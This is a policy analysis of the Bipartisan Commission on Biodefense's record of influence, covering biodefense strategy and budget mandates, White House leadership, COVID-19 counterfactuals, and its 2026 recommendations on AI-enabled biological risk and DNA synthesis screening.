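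A smaller success followed a similar course. The 2015 panel wanted the White House budget office to analyse biodefense spending across all agencies, because nobody knew the total. Congress asked for this analysis in reports accompanying its spending bills for 2019 and 2020, but the budget office did not produce it. Congress then permanently required the office to produce one every year, in the act for fiscal year 2021. The first analysis, in January 2023, put spending in fiscal year 2022 at about $12 billion across 16 departments and agencies. Outside groups had estimated about $6 billion a year, although they may have counted different things.

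The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense complained in 2024 that the budget office had neither broken the total down by agency nor compared it with the strategy. The analysis therefore can't yet be used to find gaps and duplication, which was the panel's main purpose for it.

### The Vice President and the White House staff

The first recommendation of 2015 was to put the Vice President in charge of biodefense. The panel argued that no department can tell another what to do, so the leader had to sit in the White House and speak for the president. It also wanted someone whose attention would outlast a crisis. White House arrangements since 2001 support its complaint about that:

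| Administration | Arrangement for biodefense |
|---|---|
| George W. Bush | Created a special assistant to the president for health and biodefense |
| Obama | Abolished that post after the 2009 influenza pandemic, appointed a temporary Ebola coordinator, then set up a directorate in the National Security Council (NSC) |
| Trump, first term | Abolished the directorate, then put Pence in charge of the COVID-19 response |
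| Biden | Restored the directorate and opened a separate pandemic office that Congress had required |
| Trump, second term | Moved pandemic work into the NSC and cut the staff |

The Obama administration considered the panel's proposal and chose the NSC directorate instead. Trump put Pence in charge of the COVID-19 response in February 2020 but gave him no authority over biodefense more broadly, and Biden also kept biodefense in the NSC. Pence's appointment was a weak test of the idea, because he took over after the virus had arrived and had no new authority over the White House's other policy councils. But the Commission judged the federal response that autumn ineffective, so a Vice President's involvement was not enough to make it effective.

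By March 2021 the Commission accepted that the NSC might be the second-best choice, and proposed a deputy national security advisor for biodefense, overseen by the Vice President. In 2024 it recommended that the National Security Advisor lead biodefense, with a deputy for daily work and the Vice President's office as one of several sources of advice. This fits awkwardly with its 2021 statement that the National Security Advisor "has too much on their plate" to give biodefense sustained attention. The deputy is meant to solve that problem, but the Commission was also moving towards what presidents would accept.

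I think this recommendation failed mainly because only the president could adopt it. Congress could write a strategy into a defense bill, and the Commission had allies in Congress who could help. Those allies had much less power to make a president give the vice president a job.

Congress tried to fix White House leadership on biodefense in its own way. In December 2022, it created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy through the spending act for 2023. The new office did not absorb the NSC directorate, so two teams shared the work, and the Commission thought this complicated matters more than Congress had realized.

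The office soon lost most of its staff. Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* reported that departures in summer 2025 left the White House without a senior official for pandemic preparedness, biosecurity or biodefense. The office had 15 employees in 2024 and two in 2026, according to *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), an item in the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest. Across the White House, as many as thirty staff worked on biological security at the end of the Biden administration. The Atlantic Council, citing the Washington Post, noted that at times after the cuts, nobody worked on it full time.

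The Atlantic Council article defends part of this, arguing that a reorganization is not in itself a sign of decline and that moving pandemic work into the NSC ended an unhelpful split. This fits the Commission's complaint about having two teams, but merging the teams did not require removing nearly all their members. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* has since reported a revival of biosecurity work, prompted by fears about AI.

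GAO had a related problem. For *Biodefense* (2021), GAO counted 74 exercises that agencies held together between 2009 and 2019 to practise for biological incidents, and studied a selection of 19 reports written after exercises and real events. It found that agencies had no joint way to decide which abilities to practise and did not routinely look for recurring problems. All 16 of GAO's recommendations relied on the steering committee set up in 2018. The 2022 update abolished that committee without giving its duties to anyone else, so GAO closed all 16 as "no longer valid".

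The Commission had wanted the White House to lead, but the change also made biodefense coordination more dependent on a small staff whom the next president could dismiss.

### What would have happened anyway?

Open Philanthropy's test was whether the government had adopted a priority recommendation. Neither that test nor Tama's measure of commissions' success requires that the commission caused the change. The strategy easily passes Open Philanthropy's test, but it is harder to guess what Congress and the agencies would have done if the Commission had never met.

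Outbreaks are the most obvious alternative explanation. The panel published its Blueprint a year after Ebola reached the United States, when Congress already had reason to worry about preparedness. This makes hearings an especially poor measure of the Commission's influence. The Commission counted 17 biodefense oversight hearings in the Congress of 2017 and 2018, and 50 biodefense hearings in the next one, most of them about the response to COVID-19. The Commission was pressing its recommendations throughout, so the virus explains the increase much better than the Commission's work does.

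Some recommendations asked agencies to do what they were already planning. The 2015 panel told the Department of Homeland Security to go ahead with its own pilot program to offer anthrax vaccine to emergency workers. Congress authorized a program in 2016, and by September 2020 more than 1,000 volunteers had received doses. The panel may have sped this up, but the idea was the department's. The panel also asked the White House to finish the plan for a 2012 disease surveillance strategy.

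Others wanted similar changes. The WMD Commission had called for a senior White House adviser years earlier, and GAO independently identified the lack of central authority. *Eight Commonsense Actions on Biosafety and Biosecurity*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asked the National Security Advisor to designate a lead official. Vaccine companies, including some of the Commission's donors, presumably wanted quicker contracts from BARDA too. This agreement suggests that the Commission's diagnosis was sound, but it also means the Commission's influence is less necessary to explain why its recommendations were adopted.

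The Commission doesn't separate these causes when it claims credit. When the Biden administration reported on its 2021 pandemic preparedness plan, Lieberman said the plan drew on the Commission's recommendations, according to HSToday. He may be right, but the White House wrote the plan during a pandemic that had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, and it would surely have written some plan without the Commission.

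The Commission has a stronger claim to credit when a change was specific, matched its text and came before a crisis forced it. The strategy provision does well on the first two criteria. It also passed little more than a year after the Blueprint, during a lull between Ebola and COVID-19, although Zika was in the news. The budget analysis does well too. The Commission issued a report on biodefense budgeting in 2018, and Congress first requested the analysis in February 2019, a year before COVID-19 was a concern.

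The outcome in the intelligence agencies is more mixed. The 2015 panel wanted a dedicated intelligence manager for biological threats, but Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, declined to appoint one. Congress later made the head of an existing counterproliferation center the lead for biodefense in spending legislation for fiscal year 2022. This arrangement resembles the Commission's proposal but falls short of it, and it took a pandemic to bring it about.

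I suspect the Commission deserves a large share of the credit for the strategy requirement and the budget analysis, and very little for the emergency spending of 2020. The main uncertainty is how the provisions got into the bills. The best evidence would be an account from the congressional staff who drafted them of where the text came from and what they would have written without it. Citations and thanks from politicians are weaker evidence, since a politician risks nothing by thanking a former colleague.

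### Would the Blueprint have reduced COVID-19's toll?

The Commission makes a much larger claim about the recommendations that the government did not adopt. In March 2021 it wrote that full adoption would have left the country much better prepared and greatly helped to keep COVID-19 from becoming a pandemic. A few pages later it wrote more cautiously that "we will never know" what difference full implementation of the National Biodefense Strategy would have made. In the preface to its new Blueprint in 2024, it wrote with no such caution that COVID-19 "would not have taken such a deadly toll" if the country had quickly adopted the 33 recommendations. It gave no estimate there of how many lives this would have saved.

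The timing weakens this claim. The Blueprint's five-year schedule ran until October 2020, many months after the first wave of deaths, so a government that followed it exactly could still have been working on the slower items when the virus arrived.

Some of the recommendations would probably have helped during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Commission had asked for agreed infection control guidance before an outbreak, but in 2020 health workers had to consult separate guidelines from two agencies. It had also asked for a tiered hospital system, but small hospitals had no central way to move patients to better-equipped ones. Finally, it had urged investment in vaccine technologies that developers could adapt to a new disease. Vaccines still arrived within a year, which the Commission says was faster than the most optimistic forecasts, but getting them even a few months sooner could have saved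 a great many lives.

An adopted recommendation did not necessarily help against COVID-19. The panel wanted the government to place emergency medical supplies in cities in advance. The stockpile program did so with one city, but supplied only antibiotics, which do not work against viruses. Other recommendations, such as sentencing guidelines for biological weapons and better forensic analysis, had almost no bearing on COVID-19.

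The 2015 list also had a large gap, because none of its 33 recommendations was about indoor air. In 2024 the Commission ranked the need to reduce indoor transmission first among the lessons from COVID-19, and said that neglecting it had probably led to many deaths. That view is hard to reconcile with the belief that the original list would have protected people well.

I find it plausible that better guidance, supplies and hospital coordination would have reduced American deaths, especially in the first months. The claim about preventing a pandemic is much less plausible, because the virus was spreading in many countries and US preparations could not have stopped it in most of them.

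### A list of 185 items

In 2021, 84 of the Commission's 87 action items were unfinished, and it added eleven new recommendations. Three years later it issued a Blueprint with 185 action items, more than twice as many as in 2015. One objection is that a list this long doesn't tell officials what to do first. The Blueprint lists a board for defending against organisms from space and an incinerator at an Army research base alongside the question of who runs biodefense.

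The Commission admits that its recommendations are "comprehensive and numerous" and that the government can't carry them all out at once. It highlights six subjects at the front of the 2024 Blueprint: White House leadership, the national strategy, indoor transmission, medical countermeasures, critical infrastructure, and replacing BioWatch, a failing system of airborne pathogen detectors. Highlighting them helps, but the Commission does not rank the six or compare their costs and benefits. The way the Commission counts also makes the list longer. Fifteen of the 185 items belong to a research program called the Apollo Program for Biodefense, and each refers the reader to another recommendation in the same document.

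A defender would say that the Blueprint is a stock of proposals and needn't be read as a plan. Attention can come suddenly, as it did for Hart and Rudman's homeland security agency, so it helps to have text ready for whichever committee becomes interested. The hearing handbook fits this purpose, as does George's account to the House subcommittee in 2023 of how legislators had taken up the Commission's proposals in the Farm Bill, in intelligence and defense authorization acts, and in a law on pandemic preparedness. An agriculture committee can fund animal laboratories even if it can't do much with a proposal about the National Security Advisor.

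I think this reply is right about small items that can be added to a bill Congress was going to pass anyway. It is weaker for changes that need a president's attention or a lot of money, where each additional request competes with the others. The September 2026 article recommended just six steps to the White House, beginning with putting the National Security Advisor in charge.

A long list also makes influence harder to judge. The 185 proposals cover most of the federal government, so almost any biodefense bill will contain something resembling one of them. The Commission could make its successes easier to check by naming a few priorities in advance, with dates, then reporting only on those.

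## What has the Commission said about AI, and what does its record imply for AI-bio policy advocacy?

The Commission devoted Recommendation 10 of its 2024 Blueprint to AI, arguing that AI reduces the practical know-how that laboratory work requires. It also worried that automated "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, could let more people do dangerous work unnoticed. It wrote that the country urgently needed new regulatory policies and new ways to assess these risks.

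The three action items call for less than that. Each would have Congress amend the same part of the fiscal year 2021 defense authorization act to give a task to the existing National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Interagency Committee. Under item 10a, the committee would identify the risks and the regulatory issues around them. Under 10b, it would build a framework for assessing the risks and update it every year. Under 10c, it would send Congress an annual strategy for reducing the risks, including through regulation of AI and restrictions on the use of dangerous biological research in language models. Adopting all three would give Congress plenty of advice about regulation, but AI developers would not have to do anything until Congress acted again.

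The Commission made a firmer request under a different recommendation, on synthesis screening, which means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers placing them, for signs of danger. Screening matters for AI because a harmful design on a computer has to become physical material before it can hurt anyone. In item 8d, the Commission asks the White House science office to update a national screening framework every four years, and asks Congress to amend five acts so that anyone with a federal grant involving synthetic DNA or RNA must buy from suppliers that follow the framework.

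The White House science office released such a framework on 29 April 2024, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. That was twelve days after the Blueprint, but the Commission can't take credit for the framework because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already required it (forum post, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*). The idea is also much older than the Commission. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to private efforts that followed the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002.

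### The June 2026 meeting and the July paper

Anna Eshoo, who had represented part of Silicon Valley in the House, joined the Commission in September 2025. In June 2026, the Commission held a day-long meeting on AI. The agenda in the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026) lists no commissioners except the co-chairs, so Eshoo's role in the Commission's turn to AI is unclear.

| Panel | Subject | Speakers' organisations |
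|---|---|---|
| Prompt to pathogen | Where AI systems could help someone who wants a biological weapon, and how developers' guardrails work | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| The threat actors' new playbook | How AI changes the choices of states, terrorist groups and lone attackers | MIT, RAND, a former Gryphon Scientific executive |
| Beyond the screen | Defences besides synthesis screening, such as limiting access to powerful AI tools | RAND, Perimeter Systems, Nuclear Threat Initiative, Federation of American Scientists |
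| The engine room | Whether government and outside evaluators can see enough of the computing and automated research tools behind AI | Sentinel Bio, Microsoft |

The Commission's hearing handbook had suggested mostly officials as witnesses on AI, but at this meeting three companies sent speakers, and the agenda published beforehand named no serving federal official. That lineup was better for learning what developers are doing about the risk than which rules an agency could enforce. The third panel's premise, that the country needs several layers of defence because screening alone is not enough, became a main argument of the paper that followed.

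The Commission published that paper on 7 July. It made AI the sixteenth priority of the Apollo Program for Biodefense, the research program the Commission proposed in 2021 at about $10 billion a year for ten years. AI was the first addition to the original fifteen, according to HSToday's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort*.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bases its warning partly on uplift trials, which measure how much more harm a person could do with an AI system than without it. It reports that people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. The Commission gives no source for this, although developers have published similar results. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*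 describes an Anthropic trial in early 2025 in which one employee scored 91 per cent with the company's model. That was above the 80 per cent that Anthropic treated as a sign of substantially higher risk, though the average stayed below it. Models have improved a great deal since then. But these trials score plans, which someone would still have to carry out in a laboratory.

The paper's second piece of evidence is better documented. Researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins to evade most commercial screening programs while keeping their function.

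The Commission then observes that no mandatory federal framework requires AI developers to evaluate biological risk before they release a model. A reader might expect it to ask for one. Instead, its next sentence complains that the United States has "woefully underinvested" in the capacity to evaluate such risks, and the paper goes on to list six things to invest in:

- disease surveillance and forecasting
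- diagnosis, drug discovery and response planning
- forensic tools for tracing where a pathogen came from
- watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated sequences
- secure facilities for testing AI models before deployment
- adaptive screening and monitoring of DNA suppliers, cloud labs and benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory

The fifth investment would create a place to test models and the sixth would improve screening, but neither would require developers to test their models there or suppliers to screen. The Commission cites an open letter calling for mandatory screening, but only in an endnote to a sentence about gaps in the defences. It also names no law to amend, no responsible official and no sum of money, whereas the 2024 Blueprint gave congressional staff much more detail.

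### Does consensus explain the missing mandate?

One possible explanation is that the Commission needs unanimity, and its members can agree on research spending more easily than on rules for AI companies. At least one commissioner, Raj Panjabi, wants more than the paper asks for. He argued in October in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the country needs clear triggers for action before a crisis (Panjabi 2026). Donna Shalala asked for "clear policy" as well as investment when the Commission announced the new priority.

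The kind of document seems a better explanation. The Apollo Program is a list of technologies to develop, so an addition to it would naturally be a request for money. The original fifteenth priority was technology to deter and prevent bad actors. In the 2024 Blueprint, the Commission connected that priority to item 8d, which would write a purchasing requirement into law. So its members could agree on a mandate when they were writing for Congress. They also agreed in 2024 that a strategy should address AI regulation.

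Other groups made similar choices without needing eminent politicians to agree. CSIS asked the government to fund its standards institute, test biological design tools itself and develop better screening. Mandatory testing by developers was not among its three recommendations either. The Commission may also want to emphasise what AI can do for defence. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's solutions deserve at least as much attention as its threats. Or the commissioners may think the government should build reliable tests before requiring anyone to pass them.

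On the other hand, mandatory testing was hardly an extreme proposal by that summer. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal by Anthropic that governments require leading developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. Anthropic would itself be subject to these requirements, yet it asked for more than the Commission did a month later.

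If drafts of the July paper included a testing requirement that disappeared after a commissioner objected, they could show that the need for consensus kept it out. Members or staff could also say whether anyone proposed one. Without such evidence, the best test would be a full Commission report on AI with instructions for Congress, like its 2026 report on toxins. If that report also left out mandatory testing while individual commissioners were calling for it, the need for consensus would become the likelier explanation.

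### What the government did in 2026

The White House replaced the 2024 screening framework on 5 November 2026. President Trump had ordered the replacement in May 2025 within 90 days, so it was 15 months late. The new policy has more force than the old one, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* It also closely resembles what the Commission requested.

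| | The Commission's item 8d, 2024 | White House policy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from screened suppliers | Recipients of federal grants involving synthetic DNA or RNA | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
| Who checks the suppliers | The health department, with the Commerce Department, keeps a list of verified vendors | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, tests screening systems and suppliers |
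| Information for the FBI | Details of suppliers and users, to help trace attacks | Flagged orders |
| Review | Every four years | At least every four years |
| Legal basis | Amendments to five acts | Executive policy |

The similarity is weak evidence that the Commission influenced the new policy, because the 2024 framework already tied screening to federal research funding. The policy also includes measures the Commission did not request in item 8d. Benchtop synthesizers must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

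The policy still does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a later president can change it. NIST's duties also depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST's money was secure, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on *Science*. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use.

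In July 2026, the White House announced another policy that resembles item 10a. Its rules end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous). Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. This monitoring covers much of what the Commission wanted the interagency committee to do, though through a different body and without an act of Congress. The rules do not apply to most purely computational research.

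Congress has several bills on AI-bio policy, meaning policy on how AI could help people cause biological harm or defend against it. The most ambitious is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill would require gene synthesis screening by every supplier selling to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests. This goes well beyond the Commission's item 8d, which addresses the same problem but would apply only to recipients of federal grants. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, also deals with screening.

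Of the smaller bills, S. 4363 comes closest to Recommendation 10. It would add the risks of engineering biology to the next update of the government's biodefense threat assessment. H.R. 3029 would have federal agencies research ways to improve screening standards. Other bills are closer to the investment the Commission wants, and would make biological data easier to use in AI or build a national network of cloud labs. None of the bills the Congressional Research Service describes would give the interagency committee the three tasks in Recommendation 10.

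There is no clear sign that any sponsor drew on the Commission. The Congressional Research Service's overview does not mention it. A briefing on synthesis screening by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cites another commission, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. A sponsor could have used the Blueprint without saying so, but the bills resemble it too generally to show that one did.

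The Jerusalem Post reported in August, citing the Washington Post, that OpenAI had held several briefings on biological risks with the White House and about half a dozen agencies. Because AI companies also brief the government, the Commission's access to officials is less unusual on AI and biology than it was on biodefense in 2015.

### Lessons for advocates

The Commission's record suggests that Congress will more readily order a strategy or report than move authority or money. The biodefense strategy and the budget analysis became law, while the proposals to put the Vice President in charge and to reduce the number of committees with jurisdiction did not. An advocate could reasonably begin with something like item 10b. But such requests may pass because they require so little of officials, and an annual AI risk assessment could go as badly as the first biodefense strategy did. An assessment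 is most useful if the law also specifies what must happen when a serious risk is found. This resembles Panjabi's idea of triggers, but it would make the bill harder to pass.

The first biodefense strategy came almost three years after the Blueprint. The Commission's July paper describes AI models improving markedly within months, so a strategy that took as long would cover systems no longer in use. Much of the delay came from the government, however, and other ways of changing policy face it too. A presidential order with a 90-day deadline took 18 months to produce a screening policy. Advocates can partly avoid the problem by working on physical steps such as DNA synthesis, which remain necessary however good the models become. They can also ask for rules that agencies may update without a new law. A review every four years, as in item 8d, looks too slow. NTI wants binding rules within a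 year of a law's passage and a review every two years.

A consensus body may also leave out the measures that matter most. On screening, the Commission has been more cautious than some serving politicians. Cotton and Klobuchar introduced a bill with a requirement for the whole US market, but the Commission did not endorse such a requirement in its July paper months later. A proposal too contentious for ten retired officials may therefore still attract support from both parties in Congress, and advocates who rely on the Commission to show what both parties will accept could ask for too little.

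The Commission also depends on AI companies for information, since it can't compel them to hand over test results or let its experts examine a model. This may matter less because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all sent people to its meeting, but companies still choose what to reveal. The July paper cites three OpenAI publications, two of them about the company's products for biology. The Commission wants the government to share threat information with developers, and developers to give agencies access to their models. Only the government can arrange that exchange, so it would be a good subject for finished bill text, which the July paper lacks.

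Bill text that is already written is most useful when a crisis makes Congress willing to act. The Commission's staff could probably turn Recommendation 10 into a bill within days, but AI-bio advocates already have the two screening bills to work with. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues 2026), a Harvard report, adds an appendix of legislative proposals. Advocates may now achieve more by getting the sponsors of rival bills to agree on one version and persuading the relevant committees to take it up than by drafting more. NTI is already asking the sponsors to merge their bills so that a law can pass early in the next Congress. The Commission has several former committee chairs and members, who should be good at this work.

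### Other routes

The open letter that the Commission cited was a faster way to show agreement. It appeared on the night of 3 June 2026, the day before the Commission's meeting. According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), its signatories included life scientists, technologists and former White House officials. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, as a co-organiser reports in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Its only request was that legislators make screening mandatory. This was clearer than anything the Commission asked for a month later, and more persuasive because companies that would have to comply supported it.

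However, the AI companies were endorsing a rule that would mostly bind another industry. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the responsibilities in the letter would fall on DNA suppliers, not AI developers. The letter's effect is as hard to measure as the Commission's. The November policy came five months after the letter, but Trump had ordered it a year before the letter, and Congress still hasn't passed the law the signatories wanted. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum behind screening to several causes, including national security concerns in both parties, industry support and biosecurity incidents.

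Direct lobbying allows more detail. After Trump ordered the replacement of Biden's framework for gene synthesis screening, ARI sent the White House proposals for the new one in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). It warned that screening needed a basis in law because successive administrations could reverse each other's policies. A lobbying group can respond to a particular draft within weeks and doesn't need former senators to agree on its text. But it usually lacks their standing, and officials may treat it as one more interest group.

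Some funders have also chosen a much narrower goal than the Commission's. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for the funder Sentinel Bio. By 2030, the funder wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Outsiders could check whether suppliers meet these targets, even if they could not say how much Sentinel Bio contributed. But a campaign about DNA orders may neglect other dangers, which the Commission's broader approach might catch.

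States can regulate AI developers without waiting for Congress. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons. A large state can influence how companies behave nationally, but Congress could override its rules, and the state can't order federal agencies to share what they know about threats. The Commission's AI recommendations in the 2024 Blueprint are all for Congress and federal agencies, so its record offers little evidence of how well former national officials would persuade state governments.
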